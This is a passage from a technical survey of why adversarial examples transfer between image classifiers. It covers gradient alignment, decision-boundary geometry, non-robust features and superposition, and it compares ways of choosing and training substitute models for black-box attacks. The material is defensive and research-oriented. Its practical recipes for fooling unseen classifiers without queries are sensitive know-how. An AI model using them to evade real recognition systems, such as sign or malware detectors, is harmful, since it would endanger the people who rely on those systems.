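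The test also fails to rank the substitutes by how well their examples transfer. Architecture A scored lowest, although its examples transferred best, and architecture G scored highest. One reason may be that the formula squares each departure, so systematically opposite signs would score as highly as matching ones. It also gives a pixel in an empty corner the same weight as one in the middle of a stroke.

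Maps of where the signs matched are more informative than the total score. Papernot and colleagues found that the matches clustered near the centre of the image and became more common there as the substitute trained. For each digit, the signs matched on the pixels relevant to recognizing it. Substitutes whose examples transferred less well had fewer pixels with frequent matches. The researchers called this an intuition and left a formal treatment to later work.

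### How far the target's loss rises

Demontis and colleagues derived a measure of similarity that does predict the effect of a transferred perturbation. Let $g$ be the target's input gradient and $\hat g$ the substitute's, both at the original image. If the attacker may make any change of Euclidean length $\varepsilon$, and the substitute's loss is close to linear, the best perturbation follows the substitute's gradient:

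$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\frac{\hat g}{\|\hat g\|_2}.$$

If the target's loss is also close to linear, it changes by the sum of each pixel's change multiplied by the target's own derivative:

$$\Delta J \approx g \cdot \delta = \varepsilon\,\frac{\hat g \cdot g}{\|\hat g\|_2} = \varepsilon\,\|g\|_2\,\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. The length of the substitute's gradient cancels out, so it makes no difference how steep the substitute's loss is.

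A direct attack on the target has a cosine of 1 and raises the loss by $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$, so the cosine is the fraction of the direct attack's effect that transfers. Even a small cosine can be useful. In 784 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/28, or 0.036, so a perturbation from a substitute with a cosine of 0.2 is more than five times as effective as noise of the same length.

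The fast gradient sign method limits each pixel instead of the Euclidean length, so the surviving fraction is slightly different:

$$\frac{\sum_{\text{signs match}} |g_i| \;-\; \sum_{\text{signs differ}} |g_i|}{\sum_i |g_i|}.$$

In the four-pixel example, the perturbation preserves $2.7/3.7$, or 0.73, of the direct attack's effect, although the cosine is 0.87. The formula weights each pixel by the target's own derivative, which the 2016 test did not do. If all the derivatives were equally large, matching 59% of the signs would preserve 18% of the direct attack's effect, about five times what random signs typically achieve.

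Demontis and colleagues use three measures of what makes an attack transfer:

- **Gradient size** is the length of the target's input gradient. A target with large gradients is easier to fool from any substitute.
- **Gradient alignment** is the cosine, which depends on both models.
- **Variability of the loss** is how much the substitute's loss on a given image changes when someone retrains it on a fresh sample of the same kind of data. The formula is the ordinary variance, $\mathbb{E}[J^2] - \mathbb{E}[J]^2$, taken over training sets.

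The variability of the loss surface between retrainings doesn't appear in the derivation because it matters for attacks that take many steps over an uneven surface. If the loss has different peaks after each retraining, the peak that the attacker climbs depends partly on the substitute's particular training set, and the target probably has no peak in the same place.

Gradient size and variability can be compared only between models trained by the same method. In the experiments that followed, a logistic regression had the largest gradients but was not the easiest model to fool.

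### Eights against nines

To test these measures, Demontis and colleagues trained models to distinguish 8s from 9s in MNIST. They trained each target on 5,900 digits and each substitute on a different 5,900. They used the digits' original labels to train the substitutes and never queried the target, so any similarity to the target came from the task.

The researchers trained a simple and a complex version of five kinds of substitute: two linear methods (logistic regression and ridge classifiers), support vector machines with straight boundaries, support vector machines with curved ones, and small neural networks. The simple versions had stronger regularization, a training penalty that keeps the learned function smooth. The researchers altered 1,000 test digits, each by a Euclidean distance of at most 5, and repeated everything with ten different splits of the data.

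In direct attacks, the simple version of each kind of model had smaller gradients and was harder to fool than the complex version, as the derivation predicts. In transfer attacks, examples computed on the simple version generally fooled more of the other models, and the difference was clearest for perturbations of length 2. The simple models' losses also varied less, which fits the explanation about accidental peaks.

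Simple substitutes still worked better when the researchers cut the substitutes' training data to 20%, or 1,180 digits, and the error rates barely changed. So the attack worked without queries and with little data, though telling two digits apart is an easy task. However, pushing a digit across a simple model's boundary took a larger, more visible change than pushing it across a complex model's.

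The gradient alignment results matched the theory. Pairs of models with more closely aligned gradients produced more similar perturbations. Alignment also correlated with the ratio of the target's error rate under the transferred attack to its error rate under a direct one. Both correlations were statistically significant in permutation tests. The researchers tested the second correlation using small perturbations of length 1, where the linear approximation should be most accurate.

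Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, were also easy to fool, although they have no gradient that could align with the substitute's. Demontis and colleagues examined the trees to find out why. One tree classified a digit as an 8 if a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Perturbations that change almost every pixel are likely to cross a threshold like this somewhere along each path through a tree. Some transfer therefore happens because the target is fragile in many directions, and has little to do with similar gradients.

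A second experiment, on Android malware, supports this reading. The detector checked for 5,000 features of an app, and the attacker could add at most 30. The main findings matched those for digits, except that the forests became much harder to fool, because changing so few features doesn't affect most of the trees.

An attacker cannot check the alignment beforehand, because that requires the target's gradient. Correlations over many images also do not determine the result for any single image. According to *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025), Katzir and Elovici showed in 2021 that it is nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a particular adversarial example will fool an unseen target.

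### How straight the loss is

The derivation assumes that both losses are linear over the whole perturbation. Earlier evidence for this was mixed, because a network's raw scores can rise almost in proportion to the distance the input moves, even though their path bends many times. The transfer experiments provide two more tests of the assumption.

In the replication on digits, untargeted transfer more than doubled when the attack took 11 small steps instead of one. Small steps make no difference on a linear model, so the substitutes' losses must have curved considerably over the length of the perturbation.

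Where the target's loss is close to linear, the derivation also implies that a transferred attack can't beat a direct one, because a cosine cannot exceed 1. Demontis and colleagues note that transferred attacks sometimes do beat direct ones. They explain that the target's loss surface can be uneven, or its gradient nearly useless close to the original image, so a smoother substitute can lead the attacker to a higher peak of the target's loss than the target's own gradient would.

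Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured how strongly the boundaries bend in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. For each of 100 test images, they searched for the nearest point on the boundary, then for the nearest point in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions.

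The boundary was only slightly farther away in the later directions than in the first. This contradicts the old idea that adversarial examples sit in small isolated pockets, which a second model would be unlikely to share. But the boundary was more curved in these directions than in random ones, and in ordinary networks it tended to bend away from the image, so a perturbation in a slightly wrong direction must be larger to reach it than if the boundary were flat. Paiton and colleagues did not measure transfer, so these results don't show how often an attack succeeds on a second model.

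Some researchers expect transfer to depend on the loss around the adversarial example. If the loss stays high in every direction, a target model with a slightly different loss surface should still misclassify the example. *RobustBlack* (2024) reports that results on this idea conflict.

### The gap between two boundaries

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues measured the distance between two models' decision boundaries. They moved each MNIST test digit in a straight line through input space until the first model changed its label, then measured how much earlier or later along that line the second model changed its own. They did this in three directions: towards the nearest digit of another class, towards an adversarial example, and towards a random image.

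For most pairs of models, in all three directions, the two models' decision boundaries were closer to each other than to the digit. For example, in the direction of the nearest digit of another class, the logistic regression boundary was about 4 units from the digit, and the other models' boundaries were within 1 unit of that boundary.

An ordinary neural network changed its label after an average distance of 1.64 in the adversarial direction, and a second network's boundary was another 0.32 away. A perturbation of length 1.96 or so should therefore typically fool both, and the study's attacks used perturbations of length 5. For a target trained to resist adversarial examples, the gap grew to 0.63, which is still far too small to matter at that length.

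The support vector machine was the exception. The gaps were much larger when the adversarial direction came from that model, probably because of how the implementation combined ten two-class models into one.

The study also counted how many independent directions fool both models. Tramèr and colleagues looked for perturbations at right angles to one another, each of length 5 or less, that all made the same digit change its label. They relied on a simple fact about right angles. If $k$ such directions have cosines $c_1, \dots, c_k$ with the gradient, then

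$$c_1^2 + c_2^2 + \dots + c_k^2 \le 1,$$

so they cannot all have a cosine above $1/\sqrt{k}$. Twenty-five directions can each have a cosine of 0.2, for example, but no more.

| Averages per digit | Fully connected networks | Convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| Directions that fool the first network | 44.28 | 15.18 |
| Directions that also fool the second | 24.87 | 2.24 |
| Random mixtures that fool the first | 99% | 80% |
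| Random mixtures that fool the second | 89% | 63% |

The last two rows show that the directions span a continuous region. When the researchers mixed the directions at random and kept the length at 5, most of the mixtures still worked.

For the fully connected networks, the two models share a space of about 25 dimensions in which a digit is misclassified. By the inequality above, at least one of any 25 such directions has a cosine of 0.2 or less with the target's gradient. A perturbation of this length can therefore point well away from the target's gradient and still fool the target. The study is usually quoted for the figure of 25, but for convolutional networks, the standard choice for images, the shared space had barely more than two dimensions.

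The models' decision boundaries seem closer together in the Tramèr study than the 2016 results would suggest. A single gradient step of length 5 transferred 68% of the time between the study's two convolutional networks. Only 22.35% of the examples from the main 2016 substitute transferred at $\varepsilon = 0.25$, which allows perturbations of length up to 7.

The two rates are not quite comparable because Tramèr and colleagues counted only examples that fooled the first network and whose original digits the target had classified correctly. But they also trained both networks on MNIST itself. The 2016 substitute was a much worse model of digits, so its boundary was probably farther from the target's.

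### A task on which transfer fails

Transfer is so common that it may seem inevitable. Tramèr and colleagues formulated the hypothesis that if two models are both accurate on a task and both easy to fool directly, adversarial examples made for one will fool the other. If this were true, the only way to protect a model against transfer would be to make it resistant to direct attacks as well.

They first showed that something close to the hypothesis holds for one simple task, telling 3s from 7s. Their perturbation, the difference of means, shifts each digit towards the average of the other class by a Euclidean distance of 4.

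| Model | Accuracy on ordinary digits | Accuracy on shifted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

A quadratic model's score depends on products of pairs of pixels as well as on single pixels. The shifted digits were still easy to read, though some showed a faint trace of the other digit.

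The accompanying theorem treats each model as a linear classifier applied to features that the model computes from the image. If shifting the image towards the other class's average also shifts its features towards that class's average features, and the classifier's weights are partly aligned with the shift in features, then the image shift must fool the model on some inputs.

In the experiments, linear and quadratic models whose weights did not point in that direction were inaccurate, and the quadratic features met the condition about shifts. So any accurate linear model and any accurate quadratic model for this task share a weakness. The theorem guarantees only that some inputs fool the model, not how many. The convolutional network did not meet the condition on features, but it still misclassified 24% of the shifted digits.

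Tramèr and colleagues then altered the task to make the hypothesis fail. They allowed pixels to have negative values and changed two pixels in the centre of every image. The two pixels have opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7, so their product is negative for every 3 and positive for every 7. The sign of the product therefore predicts the label perfectly.

A linear model cannot use the two-pixel clue, because neither pixel alone reveals anything about the digit. It still relies on the strokes. A quadratic model can multiply the two pixels, so it learns to rely on their product. An ordinary gradient-based perturbation fools the linear model, while flipping the sign of a central pixel fools the quadratic model by reversing the sign of the product. Neither perturbation fools the other model, although more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between linear and quadratic models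 on the unaltered digits.

Transfer is therefore not inevitable, even between two accurate models that are both easy to fool. In the counterexample, the two models give the same labels on ordinary inputs but for unrelated reasons, so their gradients have little in common. However, Tramèr and colleagues built the task for this purpose and left open whether any real data set behaves this way. An attacker could also fool both models at once by combining the two perturbations.

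### Predictive patterns that people do not use

The four premises describe when a perturbation transfers, but they don't explain why independently trained models would have similar gradients. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) look for the reason in the data. They argue that standard data sets contain non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label very well but make no sense to people and can be reversed by a small perturbation.

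A network trained only to get labels right will use any pattern that helps. Another network trained on similar data will find many of the same patterns, whatever its architecture, so a perturbation that reverses these patterns to fool the substitute can also fool the target. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) points out that this explains why examples transfer between networks with different architectures and training sets, which would be puzzling if each network's mistakes came from quirks of its own training.

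The main evidence is an experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on deliberately mislabelled pictures. They perturbed each picture until an existing network misclassified it, then labelled it with that wrong class. For example, a the photograph of a dog might be labelled "cat", though a person would still see a dog. The new network learned to classify unaltered pictures correctly. The perturbations must therefore have contained information about real cats that a second network could use, which is what transfer requires.

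Humans can sometimes make sense of the patterns in adversarial images, so it may be too strong to call them incomprehensible. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* describes a test in which people guessed which label a computer would give to adversarial images. They did much better than chance on most of the images.

### Crowded features

Two recent papers look for the cause in how a network stores what it has learned. A layer represents each feature as a direction in its activation space, and it often has more features to represent than dimensions. The directions then cannot all be at right angles, an arrangement called superposition.

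Three features in two dimensions are enough to show the problem. Spread evenly, their directions are 120 degrees apart, and the cosine between any two is $-0.5$. The network reads the strength of feature $j$ by projecting the activations onto its direction $v_j$, which gives

$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i),$$

where $a_i$ is the true strength of feature $i$. Raising either of the other features by 1 lowers the reading of feature $j$ by 0.5, although feature $j$ itself has not changed. On ordinary inputs few features are active at once, so this interference stays small. An attacker can activate many of them slightly in a combination that ordinary inputs never produce.

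Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, apply this idea to transfer. They built a task where each input number is evidence for one of several classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. They then forced small networks to represent the classes in fewer dimensions than there were classes. Perturbations found by an ordinary gradient attack closely matched the directions the theory predicted, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97.

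Whether these perturbations transferred depended on how the networks had arranged their features. The researchers compared networks that differed only in their random starting weights. With seven classes in two dimensions, the results were:

| Which classes tended to be active together | How alike the arrangements were | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Highly variable | 5% |
| Fixed pairs | Partly alike | 33% |
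| Neighbours in a ring of all seven | Nearly identical | 98% |

Networks trained on strongly correlated data can arrange their features in fewer ways, so they develop similar arrangements and similar weaknesses. Rotating a whole arrangement doesn't change its weaknesses, because the best perturbation depends only on the angles between features. In experiments on networks with as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

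The evidence from real images is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers and compared how each attack affected the uninvolved classes with how interference should affect them. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when they compressed ten classes into two dimensions, but that network was only 58.7% accurate. With ten dimensions, accuracy rose to 89.3% but the correlation fell to 0.16.

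Heavy regularization raised the correlation to 0.79 without deliberate compression, so interference could matter in some ordinary networks. The researchers say that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but not necessary for them.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In small networks that stored up to 100 features in 20 dimensions, more superposition generally made the networks easier to fool, and training them to resist attacks reduced superposition. In a full-sized image network, they had only indirect evidence that resistant versions have less superposition, and they could not vary the amount to test its effect on attacks.

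### Where the explanations disagree

Gradient alignment measures how much of an attack transfers, whatever made the gradients similar, so it is compatible with all of these explanations. The disagreement is between the explanation based on non-robust features and the one based on superposition.

The best-known evidence for non-robust features is the experiment with wrong labels. In Gorton and Lewis's interpretation, the perturbations contained interfering mixtures of genuinely useful features, and the new network learned from those. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right, because both predict that a network can learn about real cats from perturbed images of dogs.

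Ilyas and colleagues attribute a feature's fragility to the pattern in the data, so any network that learns the pattern has the same weakness. Stevinson and colleagues argue instead that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its direction interferes with those of other features. If Stevinson and colleagues are right, increasing a network's capacity without changing its training data should make it harder to fool, and two networks trained on the same data could still fail to share adversarial examples.

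Each explanation has a constructed example that supports it. In the invented task of Stevinson and colleagues, every input number was real evidence for a class and there were no misleading patterns to learn, yet the squeezed networks were still easy to fool. The altered 3s and 7s of Tramèr and colleagues fit the other explanation better. The product of the two central pixels is a predictive pattern that people would never use, and transfer failed because only one of the models could learn it.

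An experiment on realistic networks could test whether superposition or non-robust features cause transfer. Researchers would train pairs of image classifiers on the same photographs, vary only how much room the networks have for their features, and count how many adversarial examples transfer within each pair. If superposition is the cause, the transfer rate should rise with how similarly the two networks arrange their features. If non-robust features are the cause, the rate should stay about the same as long as both networks still learn the same patterns.

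## What makes a good substitute

An attacker who cannot measure gradient alignment still has to choose the substitute's architecture and how to train it. Papernot and colleagues concluded in 2016 that architecture has little effect on transfer and that the substitute's accuracy does not predict how well examples transfer. Their measurements on digits support both conclusions less strongly than they claimed. Later experiments found that the substitute's design and training can change the transfer rate severalfold.

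### Nine substitutes for one target

Papernot and colleagues trained nine substitutes for the MNIST target they ran on their own machine. Each substitute's training set started with 150 test digits and went through six rounds of augmentation. The table lists the substitutes by transfer rate at $\varepsilon = 0.4$, with the number of filters or units in each layer.

| Substitute | Convolutional layers | Ordinary layers | Accuracy, round 2 | Accuracy, round 6 | Transfer |
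|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (target's design) | 32, 64 | 200, 200 | 30.50% | 82.81% | 75.74% |
| L | 32 | 1,000, 200 | 67.73% | 75.43% | 65.95% |
| F | 32, 64 | 200 | 68.67% | 79.19% | 64.28% |
| H | 32 | 200, 200 | 56.70% | 74.67% | 63.44% |
| M | 32 | 200, 200 (sigmoid) | 62.64% | 76.04% | 62.00% |
| G | 32, 64 | none | 72.88% | 78.31% | 61.17% |
| K | none | 1,000, 500, 200 | 58.53% | 70.75% | 54.45% |
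| J | none | 1,000, 200 | 64.39% | 68.99% | 47.03% |
| I | none | 200, 200, 200 | 57.68% | 71.25% | 43.48% |

Replacing the usual rectified units with smoother sigmoid ones (H and M) lowered transfer by only 1.4 points. Convolution mattered much more than the type of unit. L and J differ only in that L begins with a convolutional layer, and leaving it out lowered transfer by 19 points. The three substitutes without convolution averaged 48.3%, compared with 63.4% for the five convolutional ones other than A.

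Papernot and colleagues report the drop but still call the effect of architecture limited. They also note that at the largest perturbations, the rates for the eight designs other than A all levelled off between 72.24% and 80.21%. Those rates must come from values of $\varepsilon$ above 0.4, where the attack can remove nearly all the contrast from a digit. A perturbation that large can make up for a poorly chosen direction, so the similar rates are weak evidence that design is unimportant at the smaller perturbations an attacker would want to use.

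The claim of "no strong correlation" between accuracy and transfer is based on three traffic-sign substitutes, the least accurate of which did at least as well as the others. Three substitutes with only two different accuracies are too few to establish whether accuracy and transfer are correlated.

The nine substitutes for the digit task show the opposite pattern. Their accuracy after six rounds and their transfer have a correlation of about 0.88, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. Without substitute A, whose design matches the target's, the correlation is still about 0.81.

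But most of that correlation comes from convolution, which raised both accuracy and transferability. Among the five convolutional substitutes other than A, the correlation is −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. So in this table, accuracy identifies the bad designs but does not help to choose among the reasonable ones.

Accuracy early in training would have been a misleading guide to transfer. After two rounds, A was by far the least accurate of the nine substitutes. An attacker who kept only the most accurate one at that point would have chosen G, which came sixth in transfer.

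Papernot and colleagues also kept the design of substitute A fixed and trained it with augmentation steps of different sizes. Its accuracy changed by no more than 3%, but raising the step from 0.1 to 0.3 cut transfer at $\varepsilon = 0.25$ from 22.35% to 10.82%. Two substitutes with the same layers and almost the same accuracy can therefore differ by a factor of two in how often their adversarial examples transfer.

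### Matching the target's design

The 2016 target was itself convolutional, so the results from the nine substitutes cannot show whether convolution helps in general or only against a target that also uses it. Juuti and colleagues varied both the target and the substitute. They trained five MNIST networks of increasing depth as targets and attacked each with substitutes of all five designs. The networks with one and two layers have no convolution, and the other three have one, two and three convolutional layers.

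They trained each substitute with the target's learning rate and number of passes over the data, and ran seven rounds of augmentation. They then attacked with iterated steps at $\varepsilon \approx 0.25$ on the 0-to-1 scale. The table gives untargeted transfer averaged over ten runs, calculated from the relative changes they report.

| Target | 1-layer substitute | 2-layer | 3-layer | 4-layer | 5-layer |
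|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 99.4% | 98.7% | 64.8% | 53.0% | 61.2% |
| 2 layers | 19.4% | 64.6% | 17.1% | 15.8% | 25.2% |
| 3 layers | 11.6% | 11.8% | 78.4% | 39.7% | 36.9% |
| 4 layers | 10.1% | 15.2% | 27.3% | 36.3% | 36.2% |
| 5 layers | 5.0% | 5.1% | 10.9% | 16.8% | 15.5% |

In 19 of the 20 mismatched pairs, transfer was lower than with a matching substitute, although in two of them the difference was negligible. For the three-layer target, the transfer rate ranged from 11.6% to 78.4% depending on the substitute's design. This is hard to reconcile with the view that architecture matters little. The smaller perturbation is a likely reason for the difference from the 2016 results.

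Convolution did not help substitutes against targets without it. The convolutional substitutes fooled the two-layer target at most 25.2% of the time, while a substitute with the target's own architecture fooled it 64.6% of the time. The 2016 drop may therefore have come from a mismatch with a convolutional target rather than a general weakness of substitutes without convolution.

The choice of target mattered at least as much as whether the substitute shared its architecture. Adversarial examples crafted on a five-layer substitute fooled the five-layer target only 15.5% of the time, but they fooled the single-layer target 61.2% of the time. An attacker may therefore do badly against a deep target even after guessing its architecture correctly.

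A substitute more complex than the target almost always agreed with the target's labels at least as often as a substitute of matching complexity did, while a simpler substitute agreed less often. An attacker who wants a good copy is therefore safer choosing a larger network, but that choice can sharply reduce how well adversarial examples transfer.

An attacker who does not know the target's design can train several substitutes and keep the one whose examples fool the target most often, as Papernot and colleagues suggest. Another option is to attack several substitutes at once.

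### Training on the target's labels

The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each training step, and a poor value can leave the substitute badly trained even on good data. The original method used a fixed learning rate of 0.01 and, against MetaMind, made ten passes over the data in each round.

Juuti and colleagues chose the learning rate and the number of training passes by cross-validation. They divided the attacker's labelled seed pictures into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this with each part as the test set. They tried 30 combinations, with learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.01 and between 10 and 320 passes. They also trained with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each step so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any of them.

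With only 100 seed digits and no synthetic queries, the new settings raised agreement from 40.0% to 82.9%. Targeted transfer rose only from 1.2% to 6.5%, so the substitute was still not a useful source of targeted attacks, even though it was a fairly good copy.

After 102,400 queries, the pattern reversed. Agreement was almost the same with either kind of training, at 95.1% and 96.0%, but tuning raised untargeted transfer from 56.2% to 77.0% and targeted transfer from 10.6% to 28.3% with the same kind of queries. Better training therefore accounts for roughly two thirds of the improvement that Juuti and colleagues achieved on digits, and better queries account for the rest.

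Dropout was responsible for much of the gain at large query counts. Only the substitutes trained with it started to transfer much better after the seventh round, and Juuti and colleagues confirmed that dropout was the cause. They suggest that the other substitutes overfitted the large synthetic training set. An attacker who trains the substitute poorly may therefore gain almost nothing from tens of thousands of labels.

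The attacker does not need to know how the owner trained the target. Substitutes with settings chosen by cross-validation did better than those that copied the target's learning rate and number of passes, perhaps because different settings work better for the attacker's small and partly synthetic data set. The attack took longer with cross-validation, averaging 26 minutes compared with 4.5 for the original recipe.

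Training the substitute on the target's probabilities rather than labels also helps, and again it improves transfer more than agreement. With 50 real images of each digit and no synthetic ones, untargeted transfer rose from 48% to 65%. Targeted transfer rose from 16% to 20% on digits and from 25% to 35% on traffic signs. Agreement rose by at most three percentage points.

The target's probabilities carry information about the slope of its output, which an attacker needs to craft perturbations but hardly needs to predict labels. The probabilities helped only when there were enough images. With five images of each digit, untargeted transfer was about 20% with or without them.

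### Stopping the training early

Other researchers have looked for better substitutes without querying the target. They train substitutes on correctly labelled data of the same kind as the target's, so their attacker needs a large labelled dataset, which the 2016 attacker lacked. These substitutes are accurate from the start, so the researchers study what else a good substitute needs.

Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, found that the best substitute is often a network that has not finished training. They trained five kinds of network on CIFAR-10 for 90 passes through the training data, saved a copy after each pass, and crafted adversarial examples on every second copy. They then compared the most effective early copy with the fully trained one, defined as the copy with the lowest loss on held-out images. They limited perturbations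 to $\varepsilon = 0.05$ on a 0-to-1 brightness scale, or about 13 of 255 brightness steps.

The best substitute was ResNet18, whose fully trained version classified 94.29% of ordinary photographs correctly. Adversarial examples crafted on that version with iterated steps and momentum made GoogLeNet, the hardest target, misclassify 73.4% of the photographs. Examples from the early version raised this rate to 94.4%. For the other four targets, the rate rose from 81–84% to at least 97%.

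Changing the substitute made more difference than using a more elaborate attack. Miller and Vosoughi also tried the intermediate level attack, which strengthens a finished perturbation by increasing its effect on one of the substitute's inner layers. With the fully trained ResNet18 as the substitute, this attack made GoogLeNet misclassify 82.9% of the photographs, well below the simpler attack's rate with the early version.

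On ImageNet the gains were usually smaller. Stopping early raised GoogLeNet's error rate from 69.3% to 81.8% when DenseNet121 was the source, but with MobileNetV2 it made almost no difference and sometimes made the attack slightly less effective.

These comparisons slightly favour early stopping, because the researchers picked the best copy after seeing how well each one transferred. On CIFAR-10, the advantage is too large and consistent for that choice to explain all of it. For all but one attack, the same copy was best against every target, so an attacker could find it by testing on other networks of their own, without querying the real target.

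Miller and Vosoughi explain the effect by two properties of the substitute. The first is how similar its gradients are to the target's. This similarity jumped shortly after the thirtieth pass, when transfer also improved, but in many cases it did not fall much afterwards, so gradient similarity alone cannot explain why further training made the substitutes worse.

The other property is curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes as the image changes. For every network except MobileNetV2, curvature was lowest at about when transfer was best, then rose as training continued. Higher curvature means a bumpier loss surface, with more accidental peaks where an iterated attack can get stuck.

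The researchers tested this interpretation with momentum, which helps an attack escape minor peaks. If curvature reflects the number of these peaks, momentum should help most on the most curved substitutes. The advantage of momentum did increase with curvature, with an average correlation of 0.86. A regression on gradient similarity, curvature and the type of source network explained 68% of the variation in the targets' accuracy under attack, but it does not establish that curvature was the cause.

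Stopping training early helps a network that has already learned the task well, but poorly trained substitutes are not better in general. The substitutes for digits had started with very little data and copied the target badly, so the tuned versions, which were often trained for longer than the originals, transferred better.

### Smoother substitutes

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, tried to reduce curvature. They began with an odd result from earlier work on adversarial training, a defence that trains a network on perturbed pictures with their correct labels. A network trained this way with small perturbations makes a better substitute than an ordinary one, but the advantage shrinks and then disappears as the perturbations get larger.

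Adversarial training flattens the loss around each training picture. Suppose that the picture lies at a low point of the loss, so that the gradient there is close to zero. Within a Euclidean distance of $\varepsilon$, the loss can then rise by about

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} J(x+\delta) - J(x) \;\approx\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma\,\varepsilon^2,$$

where $\sigma$ is the curvature in the steepest direction. The training procedure minimizes the loss at the worst nearby point, so it penalizes $\sigma$, and it does so more strongly when $\varepsilon$ is larger.

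However, the measurements also showed that as the training perturbations grew, the substitute's gradients became less similar to those of ordinarily trained targets. Curvature fell steeply at first and then only slightly, while similarity kept declining. Transfer therefore improved as long as the gain in smoothness outweighed the loss of similarity.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss of similarity to the altered training data. A substitute trained on perturbed images learns something slightly different from what the target learned. They tested this by comparing other methods that alter the data with methods that smooth the network without altering the data.

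The substitutes were ResNet18 networks for CIFAR-10 and ResNet50 networks for ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The attack was iterative and could change each pixel value by at most 8/255. It counted as a success only if both the substitute and the target classified the original image correctly and the altered image wrongly. The table gives untargeted success rates, averaged over four target networks from the reported rates.

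| Training of the substitute | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.1% | 27.1% |
| Adversarial training | 86.9% | 58.1% |
| Input Jacobian regularization | 94.1% | 69.8% |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 97.1% | 52.1% |
| Both of the preceding methods | 98.4% | 77.3% |
| Label smoothing, mildest setting | 50.4% | 11.5% |
| CutMix, strongest setting | 19.1% | 7.9% |

Input Jacobian regularization penalizes large derivatives of the network's raw scores with respect to the pixels. Sharpness-aware minimization looks for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. Label smoothing trains the network to assign the correct label a probability below 1. CutMix pastes part of one picture into another and mixes their labels in proportion to their areas.

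Label smoothing made the substitutes smoother on both data sets, but transfer fell to less than two thirds of the ordinary rate because their gradients had become much less similar to the targets'. Smoothness alone therefore does not make a good substitute. This qualifies the finding of Demontis and colleagues that simpler substitutes generally transfer better.

Results from the two regularization methods also suggest that transfer depends on both the substitute's smoothness and the similarity of its gradients to the target's. Input regularization produced smoother networks than sharpness-aware minimization on both data sets, but sharpness-aware minimization produced more similar gradients. Examples from input regularization transferred less well on CIFAR-10 and better on ImageNette. Combining the methods worked better than using either alone, with an average success rate on ImageNette almost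 three times that of ordinary training.

An attacker who chose the most accurate network could end up with one of the worst sources of transferable examples. Zhang and colleagues report that the data augmentation methods that gave the best accuracy on new images did worst in transfer attacks. Their regularized networks all had accuracies between about 90% and 97%. The 2016 correlation between accuracy and transfer came from substitutes that misclassified between a sixth and a third of the digits, and it does not hold for substitutes that have already learned the task.

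### Slightly robust substitutes

*Defense That Attacks* (December 2025) extends the comparison to the full ImageNet task and to vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and relate the patches to one another. The sources were three small convolutional networks and one small transformer, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. The targets were eight larger networks, also in both versions. The attack changed each pixel value by up to 16/255 and followed gradients averaged along a path from a black image to the photograph. The table gives the share of 2,000 altered photographs that the targets misclassified.

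| Source | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.1% | 51.9% |
| Adversarially trained | 73.4% | 86.8% |

The adversarially trained sources outperformed the ordinary ones by only six points against ordinary targets, but by 35 points against adversarially trained targets. The 35-point gap understates the difference, because the adversarially trained targets already misclassified between 31% and 41% of unaltered photographs. If that error rate was 35%, the ordinary sources caused errors on about 26% of the photographs that these targets would otherwise have classified correctly, and the adversarially trained sources caused errors on about 80%.

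The proposed explanation is that adversarially trained networks rely on features with an obvious meaning. In a photograph of an ostrich, the pixels that most influenced the robust DenseNet121 were on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied more on feather texture and patches of background. Other networks probably also use the ostrich's outline, so a perturbation that disrupts it should affect many of them. The only evidence for this explanation is a few example pictures, and the study did not measure curvature or gradient similarity.

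Zhang and colleagues found that strong adversarial training makes substitutes worse, but that mildly trained networks are good sources. The results of *Defense That Attacks* are consistent with this, because its networks were only slightly robust. Their training perturbations were limited to 2/255, one eighth of the size used in the transfer attack, and a direct attack at 5/255 reduced most of them to an accuracy of about 10% or less.

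Early stopping does not seem to add to this advantage. Miller and Vosoughi tested adversarially trained networks that resisted iterated attacks, using them as both source and target. Examples crafted on partly trained versions no longer transferred better than those crafted on fully trained ones.

### Using a public model

The easiest substitute to obtain is one that somebody else has trained. For its ordinary sources, *Defense That Attacks* used weights downloaded from a public collection, and it never queried the targets. Attacks from these sources produced error rates of 67.1% and 51.9%, so an attacker can do considerable damage without training anything. An attacker can also download a slightly robust source, since the study released its adversarially trained networks.

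Those rates depend on how much the source and target models had in common. All of them learned the same 1,000 ImageNet classes from the same photographs. A company's private classifier may have classes and training data that a public model does not share. When Wang and colleagues used public models to attack the sign-recognition systems in commercial cars, 28 of 30 combinations had no effect, although differences in training were only one possible reason.

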